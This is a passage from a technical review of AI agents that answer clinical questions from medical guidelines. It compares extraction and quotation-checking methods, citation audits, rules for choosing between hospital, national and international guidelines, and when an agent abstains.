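| Line numbers | 94% / 54% | 57% / 23% | 94% / 15% |
| Draft, then extract | 87% / 42% | 64% / 12% | 92% / 23% |
| Safety labels | 80% / 74% | 49% / 41% | 88% / 37% |

Line numbers had the highest recall on the short protocols, but this is partly because of the prompts. Under the line-number prompt, the model had to return as many relevant lines as possible and include a line when in doubt, while under the copy and safety prompts it had to return as little text as possible. The results can't show how much of the recall comes from the line numbers themselves. The line-number prompt also led to long answers. On the NICE guidelines, GPT-5-mini's line-number answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers.

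The scores also depend on how the researchers made the reference answers. For UCLH, they selected lines from the protocols, which favours methods that extract text. For Somerset, clinicians wrote the answers in their own words, so even a perfect extract would not have matched many of them.

### What the clinicians found

Word counts can't show whether a missing phrase matters, so three clinicians rated the answers to the 96 UCLH questions against the original protocols. They rated two of the methods, both with GPT-OSS-120B:

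| Completeness of the answer | Line numbers | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |

The clinicians rated more of the safety-label answers "very relevant" (85.4 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for line numbers) because those answers were short and to the point. But one in six lacked something important, and in acute care a missing drug is usually a bigger problem than an unnecessary paragraph. For example, the safety-label answer on treating pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, gave the main drugs but omitted the stomach-protecting drug that the protocol prescribes with them, the advice on digestive side effects, and the cardiology follow-up. The label didn't prevent these omissions, even though the prompt had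 asked the model to keep any safety-critical sentences.

These ratings are encouraging for line numbers but not conclusive. The 96 answers had no major omissions, but their true rate could still be about 3 percent. The three clinicians co-wrote the paper, and one had helped to create the UCLH questions and answers. They rated 12 questions in common and all agreed about completeness on only six, although most disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

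### Exact wording, wrong or missing lines

The line-number method guarantees the wording because the model never writes the final answer. If the model replies "14, 17–19", a program prints those lines from the stored file, so the model cannot alter a dose or invent a sentence. The model can still choose the wrong lines. The clinicians judged four of the 96 line-number answers irrelevant, although every word in them came from the hospital's protocol.

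The model also selects how much of the guideline to quote. The UCLH protocols average about ten words per line and the NICE files about six, so many lines probably contain only part of a sentence. Suppose one line of a protocol reads "give clarithromycin 500 mg twice daily" and the next reads "unless the patient takes simvastatin". A model that selects only the first line will quote it accurately but leave out the exception, which is dangerous for patients who take simvastatin. A developer can avoid this by numbering whole recommendations instead of lines and having the program print any stored exceptions with each one.

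The guarantee of exact wording covers only the stored text. Ive and colleagues converted the PDFs to plain text and corrected the result by hand, and their study did not cover tables or flowcharts. One answer about when to send home a patient with a stone in the ureter (the tube between the kidney and the bladder) omitted the stone's size and position from the criteria because the protocol gives those in a separate table.

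### Why a draft from memory can help

Drafting an answer from memory first gives the model something specific to look for in a long guideline. A rough answer that names tests, drugs and thresholds shares many more words with the relevant sentences than a question about "initial management steps" does. Ive and colleagues suggest that this explains the method's results on the NICE guidelines. With three models, it recovered 95 to 97 percent of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85 to 94 percent for the line-number method, and its answers were shorter. Both prompts asked for as much relevant text as possible, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the copy method.

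The draft doesn't have to be right. One UCLH question was about when cardioversion, which restores a normal heart rhythm, is safe for a patient with atrial fibrillation. The draft gave a rule with two thresholds, 48 hours and one week. The second step returned the protocol's own rule, which has no one-week threshold and allows cardioversion within 48 hours if nothing obvious has triggered the irregular rhythm, a condition the draft lacked.

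In this design, the output should contain only guideline text, but the model is only instructed to copy in the second step. A developer who wants a guarantee needs to add a program that matches each sentence to the guideline file. A wrong draft could also lead the model to select sentences that happen to agree with it. The model is instructed to find text that corrects the draft as well as text that supports it, but the researchers did not measure how often this works.

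Another way to make a long guideline manageable is to select the likely sections first. When Ive and colleagues did this on the NICE guidelines, the line-number method had the highest recall of medical terms, but every method found fewer terms than it had with the full text. For GPT-5-mini with line numbers, recall fell from 94 to 72 percent. Extraction methods cannot recover sentences left out of the selected sections. On the Somerset guidelines, however, selecting sections first raised the line-number method's word recall from 57 to 65 percent.

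### Quotations that support only part of a claim

Many agents write their own sentences and attach a quotation to each one. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models do this on 222 questions about four US guidelines on diabetes, cholesterol, blood pressure and the prevention of heart disease. Every model received the same guideline sections and was told to give a short answer with a word-for-word quotation after each claim. A program then looked for each quotation in the cited section, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. For the last column, the researchers changed one instruction, asking for a passage that supports every point of the claim instead of a short passage.

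| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported | Fully supported, changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

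The stronger models can now copy text fairly easily, a very different result from that of Belligoli and colleagues. Their difficulty is quoting enough text to support the whole claim. In most of the partly supported claims, the model added a detail that the quotation did not contain. For instance, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, but the exact quotation it attached gives only the dose, not when to start. Less often, a model made a recommendation stronger than its source or extended it to more patients. Of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a matching quotation, 40 overstated the strength of the recommendation.

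Claude Opus 5 had usually read the text that supported its added details but failed to quote it. When the researchers had a model search the sections again for that text, and a program confirmed the wording, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. The failure was more common in long sentences. Claims of fewer than 25 words had full support 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for claims of 35 words or more. An agent that makes one claim per sentence is therefore easier to check.

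The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 90 percent of the time, but Grok 4.3 gave every model a lower score. Claude Opus 5 also scored 43 percent instead of 37 in two repeat runs. The test conditions were favourable, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

### A procedure for checking a quotation

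Software can check a quotation in four steps before a clinician sees it. The first is to match it to the stored file. Zhang and colleagues accepted quotations that matched exactly or differed only in details such as capital letters, spacing, types of dash and reference marks. This is sensible, as long as the program never ignores a difference in a decimal point or a "less than" sign. They also accepted quotations with an ellipsis if the fragments appeared in the section in the right order. That rule is too lenient for treatment advice, because an ellipsis can hide an exception or join the start of one recommendation to the end of another. Fabricated guideline excerpts can mislead models, so the program must compare the quotation with the stored file, not with the text in the prompt.

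Next, the program confirms the document and its version. A sentence from a superseded guideline will still match the old file word for word, so the program needs a record of which edition is current and which country or hospital it applies to. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists how current the source is, the population, and the authority of the issuing body among the points to check.

The third step is to check whether the quotation supports the recommendation. An ordinary program can compare drug names, doses and durations, and can flag a recommendation that uses "should" where the guideline uses "consider". It is harder to judge whether the patient has the condition described in the quotation, and this requires a model or a clinician.

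Finally, the software looks for exceptions that the quotation leaves out. These may be in the next sentence, a note under a table, the scope statement or another chapter. If developers have linked each recommendation to its exceptions, the software can print them together. Otherwise, it can search the whole guideline for facts from the patient's record, such as pregnancy or kidney disease, and show the clinician any passage that mentions them.

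The last step can change the decision even when the recommendation passes the other three. Suppose a pregnant woman has moderately severe pneumonia and a penicillin allergy. The agent recommends doxycycline and quotes word for word the row of NICE's table that covers moderate disease with a penicillin allergy.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the words match the stored file? | Yes |
| Is it the right document and the current version? | Yes, NICE guideline NG250 |
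| Does the quotation support the recommendation? | Yes, the row lists doxycycline for this severity and allergy |
| Does the guideline contain an exception? | Yes, a note to the table names erythromycin as the preferred drug in pregnancy, and another tells clinicians to consult the drug formulary |

Doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy because it can affect the baby's teeth and bones. A clinician who saw only the quotation would have good reason to trust it because every word is correct and the row fits the diagnosis. But the quotation is misleading because it leaves out the pregnancy restriction, which is in a different part of the table.

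### Quoting a condensed guideline

An agent that works from a flowchart can quote the flowchart exactly and still misquote the guideline, as with the branch for pregnant patients in the pneumonia flowchart shown earlier. The developer wrote the wording of that branch, but a program that matched the agent's answer to the flowchart would accept the quotation. HemaGuide's list of visited nodes has the same limitation.

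To quote the guideline itself, each node must point to the sentence it came from:

```
Node:     low severity, penicillin allergy, pregnant
Action:   erythromycin 500 mg four times a day, 5 days
Source:   NICE NG250, recommendation 1.6.2
Passages: table row, page 19; note on macrolides, page 24
Edition:  date of the stored PDF
```

The agent can follow the node, but the program should print the original passages next to it. The clinician can then notice that the node omits NICE's condition "if a macrolide is needed". If several passages contributed to a node, as here, the node needs a pointer to each.

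Converting a guideline to text can cause the same problem, even when nobody deliberately condenses it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o transcribed the guidelines' figures and tables into text. A quotation from one of those tables could therefore match the stored text exactly and pass the check even if GPT-4o had misread a number. For tables that contain doses, a developer should have a person compare the stored text with the published page, or show the clinician an image of the original table.

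### Audits of medical citations

Researchers were checking whether medical citations support their claims before quotations became common. The best-known method is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) first described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* A model splits the answer into statements, so that a sentence giving one percentage for men and another for women becomes two. Software downloads the cited web pages, and GPT-4 judges whether each page supports each statement. A statement counts as supported if at least one page supports it, and an answer counts as fully supported only if all its statements are.

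GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88 percent of 284 pairs, which was better than the average agreement between the doctors themselves. The method is lenient in that a statement can get credit from a source the model cited for something else. That leniency can't explain the high share of unsupported answers that Wu and colleagues reported. In the 2024 tests, models without web access often invented web addresses, and only 40 to 70 percent of their links led to a real page.

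Later audits suggest that irrelevant sources are now a bigger problem than invented ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, checked whether the cited papers existed and then whether they supported the claim. Nearly all the papers cited by Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, but only 30 percent of Qwen3.6's and 41 percent of DeepSeek-V4's fully supported the claim, while 20 and 13 percent, respectively, did not support it at all. These figures are rough because language models judged the support from titles and abstracts alone, and the full papers may contain more. Zhang and colleagues report a similar finding from VERICITE, a 2026 audit of medical answers based on retrieved text, in which only a minority of cited claims followed from their source.

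Other researchers build the audit into the system that writes the answer. *MedCite* (2025) retrieves sources before writing the answer and searches for citations afterwards, and its developers asked doctors to verify the results. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits an answer into single facts, checks each against the source documents and revises the answer. The method helped small models more than large ones. The paper also cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations substantially more when these were shown as separate claims linked to guidelines. Greater trust is useful only if the links are right, so presenting sources this way makes a reliable check more important.

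### DIASENTINEL: checks before the report appears

Shueh, Chen and colleagues built several of these checks into a hospital system in Taiwan. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within a year and writes a report with advice from the American Diabetes Association's guideline. It does not prescribe drugs or doses. The software divides the guideline into 382 passages and stores each one's source, section and page number. When the model bases a recommendation on a retrieved passage, the report cites those details. The model doesn't have to recall page numbers, which removes the most obvious source of invented ones.

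The model can still attach a real page to the wrong advice, so another part of the system checks the report. Ordinary code compares the risk score, laboratory values, trends over time and cited sources with the stored data. A language model then judges whether the cited passages support the recommendations. Shueh and colleagues tested the code on 24 invented cases, 12 of which contained a deliberate error, and it caught every error without raising false alarms. In a separate test, the language model accepted all 20 supported claims but failed to reject four of 20 unsupported ones. For three of those four, it had answered "uncertain", which the software treats as a pass. A treatment agent should stop when it gets that answer.

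These tests are small, and the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so they don't show how the checks would perform on the mistakes that models make in practice. Qwen2.5-14B both writes the report and checks it, so it may misunderstand the same things in both steps. A precise page number is also little help if the search misses the relevant page. In a test with 49 answerable questions, the search placed the right passages among its top five results about three quarters of the time.

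DIASENTINEL also leaves open how a treatment agent should handle unsupported advice and failed checks. Advice without support in the guideline appears in the report as general guidance with no citation, which would break the rule that a guideline-grounded agent must not add treatment content of its own. The checks never block a report. They flag a problem, show the clinician the conflicting facts and log the result. The clinician makes the final decision and can accept or override each warning, but a busy clinician may read the advice and skip the warning.

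### GLEAN: checking the steps behind a decision

An agent can quote the right passage even after examining the case carelessly. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) address this in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* with GLEAN, a program that compares each step of an agent's work with a guideline. They tested it on diagnosing three abdominal diseases, including pancreatitis, using patient records from a US hospital database. The agent could ask for a physical examination, laboratory results or a scan before naming a disease.

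A language model judges whether each step agrees with the guideline. GLEAN turns the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score s between 0 and 1, then converts that score into log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which are 0 at a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. GLEAN then adds up the log-odds, giving the last step full weight and halving the weight for each step further back. With scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the log-odds are 1.39, 0 and 2.20, and the total is 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0 + 2.20 = 2.54. A statistical model fitted to 100 diagnoses with known outcomes converts this total into a probability that the diagnosis is correct. If the result is too uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline and checks whether the steps would fit a competing disease equally well.

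The amount of guideline text made a large difference. The researchers measured how often a correct diagnosis received a higher probability than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.63 without a guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed text. This suggests that condensing a guideline too far makes it less useful for checking an agent. Using three guidelines and the extra checks raised the score to 0.95, but 13 percent of the diagnoses in the more confident half were still wrong.

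Three clinicians who reviewed 50 of the cases rated the probabilities 4.12 out of 5 for usefulness and commented that the probabilities helped show where to look. A treatment agent could use the same approach to check whether it had assessed severity, asked about allergies and ruled out sepsis before choosing an antibiotic. But GLEAN has been tested only on diagnosis, and it doesn't check quotations, so a high probability would not rule out a wrong dose or a missing exception.

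## Deciding between hospital, national and international guidelines

An agent can quote a guideline accurately but choose the wrong one. An English hospital may keep its own pneumonia protocol in the same library as NICE's national guideline and the American Thoracic Society's guideline, and these can differ. For mild pneumonia, NICE's table gives five days of antibiotics, while the American society suggests three or four for outpatients who have become stable. The agent needs a precedence rule, which is a stated order for choosing between applicable guidelines that differ. A developer can put this order in the prompt or have a program apply it before the model receives any text.

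### Why guidelines differ

Antibiotic advice varies partly because resistance differs from place to place. For pneumonia that begins in hospital, NICE's *Hospital-acquired pneumonia* (2025) names co-amoxiclav as the first choice for patients who have non-severe symptoms and are not at higher risk of resistance. For patients allergic to penicillin, it lists options such as doxycycline but tells clinicians to rely on "specialist microbiological advice and local resistance data", which a national guideline cannot include. A 2019 NICE summary, since replaced, asked clinicians to consider resistance on the individual ward.

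Hospitals also change their practice before national bodies change their guidelines. When NICE consulted on its earlier advice, the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy objected that most hospitals had moved away from giving adults cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics. NICE kept the drugs in its table but put more emphasis on local resistance and specialist advice.

The choice of guideline also depends on equipment and how care is organised. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, give the example of suspected stroke. US protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean pathways favour early MRI, which reveals more about the cause and the likely outcome. A hospital without an MRI scanner available at night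 can't follow the French pathway. For cancer drugs, approval and payment also differ. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* lists rapid changes in drug labels and reimbursement among the reasons that oncology guidelines are hard to keep current.

A hospital can base its protocol on existing guidelines. In the ADAPTE process, a local panel looks for guidelines on its clinical questions and checks their quality, age and fit with local conditions before using or changing their recommendations. In GRADE-ADOLOPMENT, the panel considers each existing recommendation along with the evidence and local factors such as cost and feasibility, then adopts it, adapts it or develops a new one. If the panel records its reasons, an agent can show them to the clinician. Without that record, it is hard to tell whether a difference from the original guideline was deliberate or an oversight.

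### What models do without a precedence rule

An agent without a precedence rule often favours American guidelines. Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote 30 cases in which a US guideline and one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe recommended different brain or spine imaging. They tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. When the prompt contained only the case, each model followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French lowered this only slightly, to between 24 and 26 cases.

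The researchers then named the guideline that the model should use. They repeated this test with web search switched on, and again with the full guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows how often each model followed the named guideline, first for US guidelines and then for the others:

| What the model had | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline's name | 77% / 37% | 80% / 30% | 87% / 30% |
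| The name and web search | 90% / 80% | 83% / 63% | 80% / 50% |
| The name and the full PDF | 100% / 90% | 93% / 80% | 93% / 87% |

Naming a guideline helps only if the model can reproduce its contents, and these models reproduced US guidelines much more accurately than others. Google's medical model, MedGemma 1.5, did no better than the general models, though it is also far smaller. It followed the named guideline in 15 of 30 US cases but only 1 of 30 non-US cases.

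The researchers accessed the three general models in March and April 2025, and newer models may do better. They chose cases where guidelines conflict, so the figures overstate how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary work. They also ran the search and PDF tests on the companies' websites and the other tests through a programming interface, which may account for part of the improvement. Still, the gain from attaching the text is large, so a model may be unable to follow a prompt that ranks guidelines by name without supplying them.

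### A ranking in the prompt: the head and neck tumour board

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave language models a ranking of guidelines to use for real patients at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. The prompt told the models to follow the German S3 guideline first (S3 is the most rigorous class of German guideline), then those of the European Society for Medical Oncology, and to use those of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network only as a supplement. The models received none of these texts and had to cite them from memory. The researchers call this "guideline-instructed", as opposed to guideline-grounded.

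They tested two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop so that patient data stayed inside the hospital. The study included 17 patients. The tumour board made its decision as usual before reading both models' recommendations. It could then change its decision only if a recommendation included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

| Result | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
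|---|---|---|
| Same aim as the board (cure or palliative care) | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Included the board's first-line treatment | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Gave it as the first-line treatment | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Board members' ratings that flagged a possible hazard | 25 of 93 | 14 of 83 |

The board changed one decision, adding an examination because Gemma-3-12b had flagged a CT finding that nobody had followed up. The suggestion was useful, but it came from reading the patient's file, not from ranking guidelines. In seven cases gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment and recommended more tests.

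Some errors concerned treatment rules, such as recommending additional therapy after surgery for patients without the relevant risk factors, or omitting it for patients who had them. Access to the guideline text might have prevented these errors, but it would not have helped when a model mistook a diagnostic examination with tissue sampling for an operation to remove the tumour.

The percentages are very uncertain because the study included only 17 patients. It also didn't measure whether the models followed the ranking, so nobody knows how often a recommendation came from the S3 guideline. The same prompt limited answers to 100 words, which was easier to check. The median answer was 105 words for gpt-oss-20b and 256 for gemma-3-12b. The researchers recommend that future systems supply the guideline passages. This study's setup would have had little room for them, because the prompt, the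 case and the answer had to fit within 4,096 tokens.

### A precedence rule as an algorithm

A program can apply the order before the model writes anything:

1. Keep the documents that cover this patient.
2. Drop editions that the publisher has replaced and protocols that have expired.
3. Rank the remaining documents by authority, with the hospital's protocol first, then the national guideline, then international and foreign ones. The highest-ranked document with an applicable recommendation governs.
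4. Compare that recommendation with the others, and report any remaining conflict over the drug, dose, duration or patient group.

Ordinary code can handle the second and third steps if each document has a record of its publisher, country, dates and replacements. It can guarantee the same order every time, but not that the records are right. The first and last steps often need a model or a clinician, because they depend on what the patient has and what the texts mean.

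*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better (2026)* provides some evidence for leaving selection to code in its tests of MedDEx, a system that plans cancer treatment from nine guidelines. When a language model replaced the rules that select the clinical scenario, agreement on the treatment plan fell by 4.7 percentage points. Giving the model all nine guidelines instead of the selected one lowered agreement by 15.7 points. This test involved finding relevant text, not settling disputes between guidelines, but an agent that puts every competing document in the prompt faces a similar problem.

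A guideline's title may not show which patients it covers. In its 2019 summary, NICE advised clinicians to consider the antibiotics for community-acquired pneumonia in patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia if symptoms began three to five days after admission and the risk of resistance was not raised. A program that matched patients to guidelines only by the term "hospital-acquired" would have missed this exception.

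According to NICE's *Update information* (2025), guideline NG250 replaced two separate pneumonia guidelines from 2019 and partly replaced CG191 from 2014. A program that looks for a newer file with the same number would keep the old guidelines, so each record needs a "replaced by" field. Each recommendation also needs its own date, because NICE marks some recommendations in the 2025 guideline "[2019]" or "[2014]" when nobody has reviewed their evidence since then.

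Zoller and colleagues automated part of this work in HemaGuide, which sends alerts when its source guidelines have new versions. An alert doesn't correct the flowchart, so the hospital still needs someone to read the change and a rule for what the agent does until the flowchart is corrected. The flowcharts combine European guidelines with the hospital's own procedures, so whoever writes one settles any disagreement between them in advance. The clinician can't see which source the flowchart follows unless the developer records it.

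### The rule applied to a patient with pneumonia

Suppose a woman comes to an English hospital with mild community-acquired pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, and the doctor plans to send her home. The hospital has this protocol, which is invented for the example:

> INVENTED PROTOCOL. Approved March 2026, expires March 2028. For adults with low-severity community-acquired pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, give doxycycline 200 mg on day 1, then 100 mg daily on days 2 to 5. Do not use clarithromycin, because resistance to it is common in this area. This protocol does not cover pregnancy.

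The agent's library contains five documents on pneumonia:

| Document | Covers her? | Current? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hospital protocol | Yes | Yes | Governs |
| NICE guideline NG250 | Yes | Yes | Ranked second |
| American Thoracic Society guideline, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Ranked third |
| NICE guideline on community-acquired pneumonia, 2019 | Yes | No | Dropped |
| NICE summary on hospital-acquired pneumonia, 2025 | No | Yes | Dropped |

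The agent recommends doxycycline for five days and cites the hospital protocol. It adds that NICE also offers clarithromycin, which the hospital excludes because of resistance, and that the American guideline suggests a shorter course if the patient becomes stable. The doctor can see where the guidelines disagree and still gets a clear recommendation.

Now suppose she is pregnant. The algorithm rules out the hospital protocol at the first step, so the agent follows NICE and recommends erythromycin. But erythromycin and clarithromycin are both macrolides, and bacteria that resist one usually resist the other, so erythromycin may not work in this hospital even though the algorithm followed its order correctly. To prevent this, a developer can store the resistance finding separately from the protocol, as a fact that applies to every patient. The agent would then show the NICE recommendation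 with a warning and refer the doctor to a microbiologist.

### ARCagent's register of known conflicts

The last step of the algorithm works only if the agent detects that two guidelines disagree. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026), a system that answers questions about myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), lists known conflicts in advance. NICE's 2021 guideline prohibits graded exercise therapy, a programme of fixed increases in activity, and rejects cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking therapy) as a primary treatment. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, appraised the same clinical trial differently and reported a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy.

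ARCagent's register covers four conflicts, over the two therapies, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. Each has a list of trigger phrases in medical and everyday language. If a question contains one of these phrases, the software raises the scores of passages involved in the conflict by 1 point and compares their sources' positions. If the positions differ, it adds an instruction to the prompt to present and cite both sides. If no phrase matches, it lowers the scores of those passages by 2 points so that the agent doesn't raise a dispute the user didn't ask about.

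This penalty is risky because the register marks NICE's passages on exercise therapy as part of the conflict, as well as IQWiG's. If a doctor asks how to help a patient "get fitter" and that phrase isn't on the list, the software ranks the passages containing NICE's prohibition lower. A treatment agent would do better to check the recommendation it is about to make for conflicts, whatever words the doctor used.

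Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions, with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, checking each answer for the required points. Three medical graduate students also rated 50 question-and-answer pairs. ARCagent runs on Grok-4.20, and the "retrieval-first" version lacks the adjusted ranking:

| System | All questions | Guideline conflicts | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCagent | 95.3 | 92.5 | 93.6 |
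| ARCagent, retrieval-first | 89.3 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| Grok-4.20 alone | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 90.2 | 89.4 | 93.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.8 |

Ordinary retrieval made Grok slightly worse on conflict questions, and the full system made it better. This fits the idea that a search for similar text can return only one side of a dispute. But the full system also boosts passages by topic, so the register may account for only part of the improvement. Human raters scored Grok alone slightly above ARCagent, although 50 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

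The paper's showcase example is also unreliable. Its text describes Grok as treating exercise therapy as an established approach, but Grok's answer in the table correctly states that NICE advises against it. The answer does omit the disagreement between NICE and IQWiG.

ARCagent doesn't choose between the two bodies, which is reasonable for a public information service. But doctors in England and Germany work under different authorities. A treatment agent can use such a register to detect the conflict and a precedence rule to mark which guideline applies locally.

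### Products that use hospital documents

Commercial products already combine hospital documents with published guidelines. OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT for Healthcare in January and said its responses could incorporate a hospital's approved policies and care pathways through systems such as Microsoft SharePoint. According to the help page, *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, answers "reflect" those documents, and the system automatically selects appropriate sources for each question. In September, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a connection to patient records in Epic, a widely used hospital record system, and to nine official data sources.

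None of these three pages states which takes precedence when a hospital's pathway and a national guideline disagree. OpenAI may have an internal rule, but a hospital can't rely on one it hasn't seen. The product lets teams share reusable templates, so a hospital could write its own order of precedence into one. The hospital would still have to test whether the model follows that instruction.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that the Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels built into Epic. It runs the open model Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server and searches patient records, medical literature and the hospital's internal procedures and guidelines. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it, 11 percent of them to get help with clinical decisions.

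The developers considered the internal documents "incomplete and secondary during clinical practice", and indexed them with Microsoft's standard software. It didn't extract images or tables, which often contain a hospital protocol's flowcharts and doses. Clinicians can choose which sources contribute to an answer and open the documents behind it, but the paper gives no rule for when sources conflict. In effect, clinicians have to notice a conflict and resolve it themselves. A hospital that wants its own protocols to take priority would first need to make them fully readable to the software.

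### When the hospital's protocol is out of date

There are good reasons to put the hospital's protocol first. It takes account of local bacteria, drugs and equipment, and a named committee has approved it and can answer for it. National practice also matters for accountability. Bazerbachi and colleagues note that the standard in French malpractice law is what a reasonable clinician working in France would do, so a foreign guideline chosen by a model would be a poor defence.

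But the same rule can keep outdated advice in use. In 2025, NICE shortened antibiotic treatment from five days to three for children aged 3 months to 11 years with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia and no complications or underlying disease. Suppose a hospital copied the five-day course into its protocol in 2024 and set it to expire in 2027. An agent that always puts the hospital's protocol first will keep recommending five days, accurately quoting a protocol that is still officially current.

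A review date limits how long an error in a hospital protocol can last, but the evidence may change the week after a committee signs the protocol. Switching automatically to the national guideline when the protocol expires could discard sound local advice, as in the example of macrolide resistance. A hospital could instead allow a short grace period in which the agent shows the expired protocol with a warning and the clinician confirms it.

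Comparing dates works better. If the hospital approved its protocol after the national guideline last changed, a difference between them may well be deliberate. If the national guideline changed later, the hospital committee can't have considered the final text, and the agent should flag the protocol as possibly outdated. This would catch the five-day course for children even though the protocol hasn't expired. The comparison should use the date of the evidence behind each recommendation, because a document with a new cover date may still contain old advice.

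Safety alerts should take precedence over every guideline in the ranking, since even national guidelines can take years to reflect them. In January 2024, the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, restricted fluoroquinolones, the family of antibiotics that includes levofloxacin, to cases where other commonly recommended antibiotics are inappropriate. NICE put a notice about the restriction on the web page of its older guideline on hospital-acquired pneumonia and began assessing the effect on its recommendations. It didn't update the drug table in the new guideline to reflect the alert until January 2026. An agent that worked from a stored PDF could have missed the notice.

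A program can search a list of current alerts for any that concern a recommended drug and are newer than the recommendation. The agent should show any such alert beside the recommendation and ask the clinician to confirm that the alternatives are unsuitable. Blocking the drug would often be wrong. NICE, for example, still lists levofloxacin for severe pneumonia in patients with a penicillin allergy, for whom the usual antibiotics may be unsuitable.

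Showing both texts lets the clinician judge a disagreement that the rule can't settle. *Position* criticises an answer from OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians, because it left out newer guidelines and did not indicate that they might interpret laboratory results differently. Showing a second text would have revealed this. But a doctor on a night shift is less well placed than the hospital's committee to weigh resistance data, and will stop reading the comparisons if every answer includes one. The agent should therefore show the second text only when it would change the treatment, mark which text governs, and give both dates. It can also report the difference to the committee responsible for the protocol, so that the committee can correct the text for future patients.

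## What the agent does when no guideline applies

A precedence rule can't help when no guideline covers the patient. The agent should then usually abstain, which means declining to recommend a treatment, giving the reason and referring the case to a clinician. How often no guideline applies depends on the patients and the guideline library. GuideSkill's guidelines covered the correct diagnosis in 56.5 percent of its test cases, while *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) found relevant text for 96.5 percent of the questions in one test of an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Abstaining isn't always right, though, because a recommendation can be missing for several reasons.

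### Five causes of a gap

In each of these situations, the agent's prompt may contain no recommendation that fits the patient:

| Cause | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline exists | Plasma cell leukaemia, a rare blood cancer, has progressed after several treatments and no standard option is left | Refer to the tumour board and list what the agent searched |
| The guideline excludes the patient | A patient develops pneumonia on a ventilator, which NICE's pneumonia guideline does not cover | Name the exclusion and look for a guideline that covers the patient, otherwise refer |
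| The panel found too little evidence | An adult asks about multivitamins to prevent heart disease, for which the US Preventive Services Task Force found insufficient evidence in 2022 | Quote the panel's conclusion and leave the decision to clinician and patient |
| The guideline is not in the library | A nurse asks a library of maternity guidelines about an infected burn | State what the library covers, refer, and tell whoever maintains it |
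| The search missed the guideline | A midwife asks about "hyperemesis gravidarum", but the search finds the treatment passage only under "severe nausea" | Search again with other terms |

Tan and colleagues note that rare diseases and very complex cases often lack the evidence for a robust guideline. The agent can't prove that no guideline exists, but it can report which sources it searched and when, so the specialist doesn't have to repeat the search.

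When a panel has found too little evidence to judge a treatment, such as vitamins, its guideline still applies, and the agent can give a fully grounded answer by quoting the panel's conclusion. Recommending the treatment would go beyond the guideline, and abstaining without reporting the conclusion might send the clinician looking for an answer that the panel had already failed to find.

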